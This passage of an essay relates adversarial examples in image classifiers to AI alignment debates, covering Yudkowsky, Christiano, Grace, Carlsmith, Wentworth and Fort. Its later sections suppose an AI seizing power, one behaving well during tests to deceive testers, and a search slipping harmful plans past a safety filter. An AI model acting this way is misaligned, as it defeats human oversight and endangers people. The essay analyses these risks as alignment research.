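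Now let the program choose from all of image space. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.01, and that a plain grey image scores 0 and the best of the 100 photographs scores 20. The program gets the highest possible score by setting each value to 1 where its weight is positive and to 0 where its weight is negative. Each value then differs from grey by 0.5, so the score is

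0.5 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 753.

The highest-scoring image is a map of which weights are positive, so it looks like a bird only if those weights happen to form the shape of one. Real networks aren't simple sums, but searches that started from noise also found unrecognisable images that networks labelled with near certainty. The classifier's error rate on photographs from the feeder is still at most 0.03%, because the feeder camera would never take the image that the program found.

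### Squiggles and capacity

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One possible approach is to train a network on people's judgments of which actions are good, then have a more powerful system search for actions that the network rates highly. The network is in the same position as the bird classifier in the last example. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis worries that such a network could be right about nearly every ordinary action and still be unsafe to guide an enormous search.

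He quotes a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but that the network misclassifies. He thought that a powerful intelligence could find them, and that no physically available amount of computing power would remove them by itself. He still favoured trying to remove them, and said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.

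Christiano guessed that the problem is one of size. A network probably has to be bigger, and needs more data, to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a big enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Later results partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen greatly since 2017 with larger networks and more data, and Bartoldson and colleagues predicted a ceiling close to their estimate for people. Christiano's view would lead us to expect both findings. But getting near that ceiling with current methods would take far more computing than is feasible, even for tiny pictures and very small changes. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view could fairly say that he meant this kind of difficulty.

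The two predictions also cover different inputs. Christiano's is about small changes to natural images, whereas Yudkowsky's squiggles could be anywhere that inputs still look typical. A network could meet Christiano's standard and still have squiggles farther from natural images. Static labelled "bird" isn't a clear example of Yudkowsky's squiggles either, because it doesn't look like a typical photograph.

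Davis took the wormholes that Gaziv and colleagues found as a clue that better methods could remove the squiggles. It was reasonable to treat them as mild evidence, but Reznik and colleagues later weakened that evidence by finding that more robust networks didn't reliably agree better with people.

### Faces with noses

Yudkowsky had also argued that human values are fragile. If a programmer listed everything people value except boredom, a powerful AI might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose immediately looks wrong, but networks trained on photographs of faces don't leave out noses. All eight faces she showed from a website that generates portraits of imaginary people looked normal, and she had not selected the best, though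 she had once seen one made of neon green goo. In her view, a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A network that learns from examples makes smaller errors of a different kind.

Grace's argument doesn't require the network to be perfect. People's values differ, and one person might reach different values after different periods of reflection, so there is a region of acceptable values. She asks how far a trained system's values would be from that region, and how far is too far. She says she can't describe values close enough to human ones to survive a lot of training, yet different enough to be disastrous. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share the values it was trained on, since its real values could be almost anything.

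In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace's points one by one. They argued that existing work had already dealt with each point, or that it no longer applied after a slight change to the argument for AI risk.

A commenter on Davis's essay gave a more specific answer to the example of the faces. A face generator has seen many faces and produces another one like them, and nobody should expect strange failures from that. An optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, even if nothing like it was in the training data. The commenter added that the two tasks become the same in theory if someone asks the generator only for extremely rare outputs, and illustrated this with a video game. Suppose that only one in 10^100 random sequences of button presses beats the first opponent. A model that learns from a million random games will almost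 certainly never see a win:

1,000,000 ÷ 10^100 = one chance in 10^94.

A request for a winning game tests this model on a part of the distribution that had no influence on its training. The model could perfectly match the games it learned from and still produce nonsense when asked for a win. A defender of Grace's argument could reply that people routinely ask image generators for scenes that were surely never photographed, and get sensible pictures. Both points can be right, because an unusual combination of familiar things is much closer to the training data than a win that occurs in one of every 10^100 random games.

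Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, said he would take notice when the image that a model rates most face-like looked human. Other researchers objected that this is easy to arrange. A face generator starts from a list of random numbers, and setting them all to zero, their most probable value, gives an ordinary face. But this produces a typical face, and Soares was asking about the image with the highest score. Similarly, the most probable text according to a language model may be a single word, whereas someone who wants an excellent essay wants text that scores high for quality.

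The searches that start from static come close to Soares's challenge. With the most robust networks, they sometimes produced recognisable animals. With CLIP, they produced either natural-looking scenes or noise, depending on how the search adjusted the image. A network may therefore contain more of the human concept than a pixel search reveals, but an optimiser that is free to use a pixel search may still produce noise that the network accepts.

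Faces also differ from values in two ways that weaken Grace's analogy. First, people notice nearly every picture that fails to show a face, but they are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well. A network trained on their judgments may learn which plans look good to them. Second, an occasional green face is a minor nuisance, but a disastrous decision might be unacceptable even if it happened only once in a million times.

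### Filters and targets

In an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that AI systems built with current methods may well have strange, inhuman motivations. He also accepts that if a system pursues a long-term goal with extreme power, even a slightly wrong goal could make the future worthless to people. But he argues that developers should avoid building such systems and aim for ones that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He thinks those systems' motivations don't have to match human concepts exactly.

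Carlsmith's argument relies on the difference between classifying cat pictures and making the most cat-like image possible. A network can classify unfamiliar photographs of cats well enough even if its concept of a cat is somewhat odd. Small errors in the concept matter much more when making the most cat-like image, because the image is chosen to fit that concept as closely as possible. Carlsmith suggests that honesty should work like classification. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

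He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI might still refuse to lie in every situation that matters. Two people's ideas of honesty also differ in far-fetched cases, yet we can trust both people in most real ones. Even if the AI searched for the most schmonest action, that action might be strange without being an attempt to take over the world. A long-term goal is more dangerous because power helps achieve almost any such goal.

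Many classifiers that fail badly under a gradient search do well on ordinary photographs, which supports the distinction between the two tasks. Image results give less support to Carlsmith's impression, as a non-expert, that networks are fairly easy to train to work well on unfamiliar inputs. CLIP, for example, did barely better than guessing on the hardest Waterbirds pictures, in which only the background is unusual.

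A filter's rare errors also matter more when a system searches through many plans. Suppose the filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million, and harmful plans would achieve the system's goal better than harmless ones. If the system considers ten harmful plans, the chance that one gets through is about 0.001%. If it considers a billion, about 1,000 get through, and it may well choose one of them. Borji's adapted attack got past an alarm in a similar way.

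Carlsmith discusses this difficulty under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which a system forbidden to lie finds a harmful plan that involves no lying. He points out that a perfectly human concept of honesty would have the same weakness, because there may be ways to take over the world without telling a lie. Matching the human boundary is therefore not enough to make a filter safe. His answer depends partly on limiting what the AI can do so that few harmful plans are available, which is equivalent to having a classifier choose from only a hundred photographs.

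He still thinks that a system that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image classifier. He also thinks that strange concepts make its behaviour harder to predict, and that a system might behave well during tests to deceive the testers. He would much rather nobody had to rely on superintelligent systems whose motivations people don't understand.

### Does training pick an arbitrary function?

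In 2025 and 2026, Davis argued with defenders of an essay called "Deadly By Default" about how to explain the danger. In the essay's drawing, a teal shape represents what developers ask for in training and testing, and a black shape represents the AI they get. Many black shapes fit the teal one, and most don't resemble what the developers had in mind.

Davis agreed that superintelligence is frightening and that alignment is hard, but he thought the drawing gave a bad reason, because it implies that all the black shapes are equally likely, whereas training strongly favours simple functions. He argued that if training picked an arbitrary function, some methods that developers already use shouldn't work at all. For example, they produce useful assistants by training a language model on another model's ratings of its answers. He also mentioned adversarial examples. If they come from real patterns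 that people overlook, as Ilyas and colleagues found for many of them, the network has learned something simple that was in the data, and the developers' mistake was not noticing it.

The essay's defenders replied that this doesn't help developers much. Data contain regularities that people can't see, so the simplest function that fits the data may still be one that nobody intended. Developers then still can't predict the black shape. The defenders also thought that developers should have to show that their data rule out dangerous results, and that nobody has come close to doing so.

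The two sides disagree more about the cause of the danger than about the danger itself, but the cause affects what would help. Developers can't control the result of training by choosing better data if that result is a matter of chance. If it follows predictably from the data, they can study the connection before the stakes are high, though they could still reward the wrong thing. Davis thinks this mistake becomes more likely as AI systems learn less from human writing and more from rewards, and that sensible regulation depends on knowing which techniques are dangerous.

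For image classifiers, both descriptions are partly right, because the same network can have some adversarial examples that use patterns in the photographs and others that exploit its own quirks. Chance also seems to matter more for images very unlike the photographs, such as the fooling images, on which even two copies of AlexNet only partly agreed.

### Natural abstractions

Networks might also learn human concepts because those concepts are the best way to summarise the world. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction is a short summary of a complicated thing that keeps what we need to predict its effects on other things. For example, we can predict how a gear will turn its neighbours from its angle of rotation, without knowing the positions of its atoms. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of learning system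 will arrive at the same summaries, because the summaries depend mostly on the world.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes this as the main difference between his expectations and Yudkowsky's. If the hypothesis fails badly, nobody can reliably translate instructions such as "keep humans alive" into the terms an AI uses. The AI might protect its own version of "humans", then replace people with something that fits that version and needs fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate in that case. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right about this at about 10 to 20%.

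Image results are mixed. The similar internal descriptions of separately trained networks fit the hypothesis, and so do the wormholes. The metamers that people can't recognise count against it, as does the disagreement among the robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested. Those networks should have agreed more often if they had all found the same natural boundary.

Agreement between networks is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because networks trained on still photographs may all learn to rely on texture, while people learn from moving scenes and from handling things. The hypothesis predicts the same abstractions only for learners with broadly similar information. This makes it harder to test, because a supporter can blame almost any mismatch on the training data.

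The hypothesis is also more about the middle of a concept than its edge. We can describe a cloud of points by its average and spread without drawing a line around it. Likewise, a person and a network could agree on what birds are typically like and how they vary, but disagree about where "bird" stops. The false inclusions found by gradient searches therefore don't refute the hypothesis, though they do show that a shared summary of ordinary birds isn't enough to prevent them when an optimiser can choose any image.

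A reply to Wentworth's post raises a different doubt, which applies even if networks learn "bird" perfectly. The writer expects AI systems to share many human concepts about the outside world, such as electrons, but fewer of the concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. Whether something is "easy to understand", for example, depends on who is trying to understand it. The writer thinks human values belong largely to the second kind. "Bird" belongs mostly to the first, so success with birds would be weak evidence that a network could learn values. Wentworth's supporters can answer that a system that predicts human behaviour well needs some representation of what people value. But the writer also doubts that current training can make an AI pursue a chosen concept at all, even one it represents correctly, and suspects that this is the larger disagreement.

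### Practising on pictures

Stanislav Fort, a co-author of two of the studies on images built from noise, argued in 2024 that adversarial examples in vision are a small version of the alignment problem. In both cases, people try to teach, mainly through examples, something they do easily but can't write down. The results look excellent on ordinary tests, but a deliberate search quickly finds failures. Fort thinks researchers must solve the vision problem on the way to alignment because it is the easier of the two, with clear benchmarks and many years of research. In a 2026 study, Fort, Salvatore and Ganguli call the gap between the images that networks accept and those that people accept "exponential misalignment".

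In *The Standard Analogy*, Davis's 2024 dialogue, an optimist and a pessimist disagree about how much progress on this practice problem is worth. The optimist points to robust networks whose mistakes also affect people, and to generative classifiers that rely on shape as people do, and asks why this isn't progress on alignment. The pessimist answers that a good future might require specifying an AI's goals to 100 bits. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so 100 bits would single out about one part in 10^30. Making networks somewhat more human-like might contribute a few bits, but even ten would raise the chance of success to only about one in 10^27.

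The optimist suspects the target is much larger, as Grace does, and that a good approximation would preserve most of what people care about. Nobody has measured the 100 bits, so the calculation mainly shows how much depends on the size of the target. Image classifiers can't settle that, because how accurate a bird classifier needs to be depends on what we use it for.

The commenter who thought adversarial training treats only symptoms also doubted it could work for values. The method needs a description of what the attacker may do and a correct label for each altered example. With photographs, researchers can limit the attacker to small changes and reuse the original label. If the "attacker" is a superintelligent system searching for the best possible future, no such limit makes sense, and a future that differs slightly from a good one may not be good. Having people label each new case would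 be slow and expensive, and people may also have adversarial examples of their own, as the wormholes suggest.

Another commenter pointed out that a very large vision network had come much closer to people in preferring shape to texture, choosing shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The doubter replied that this progress had taken a decade or more. If the first very powerful AI systems learn the wrong values, a better method ten years later may not help.

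For some categories, there may be no tidy boundary to learn. One participant in the same discussion gave the example of profitable business plans, where a tiny change can sometimes turn success into failure, so the boundary would be intricate at every scale. This rarely matters for a plan that someone writes in the usual way, but it matters a great deal for one that a search has selected. The reply was that even an intricate boundary is a fact about the world, so a classifier that puts it in the wrong place is still mistaken. Either way, a business plan is a harder case than a bird, because people can look at a picture and say whether it shows a bird, but they may have to run the business to find out whether the plan was any good.
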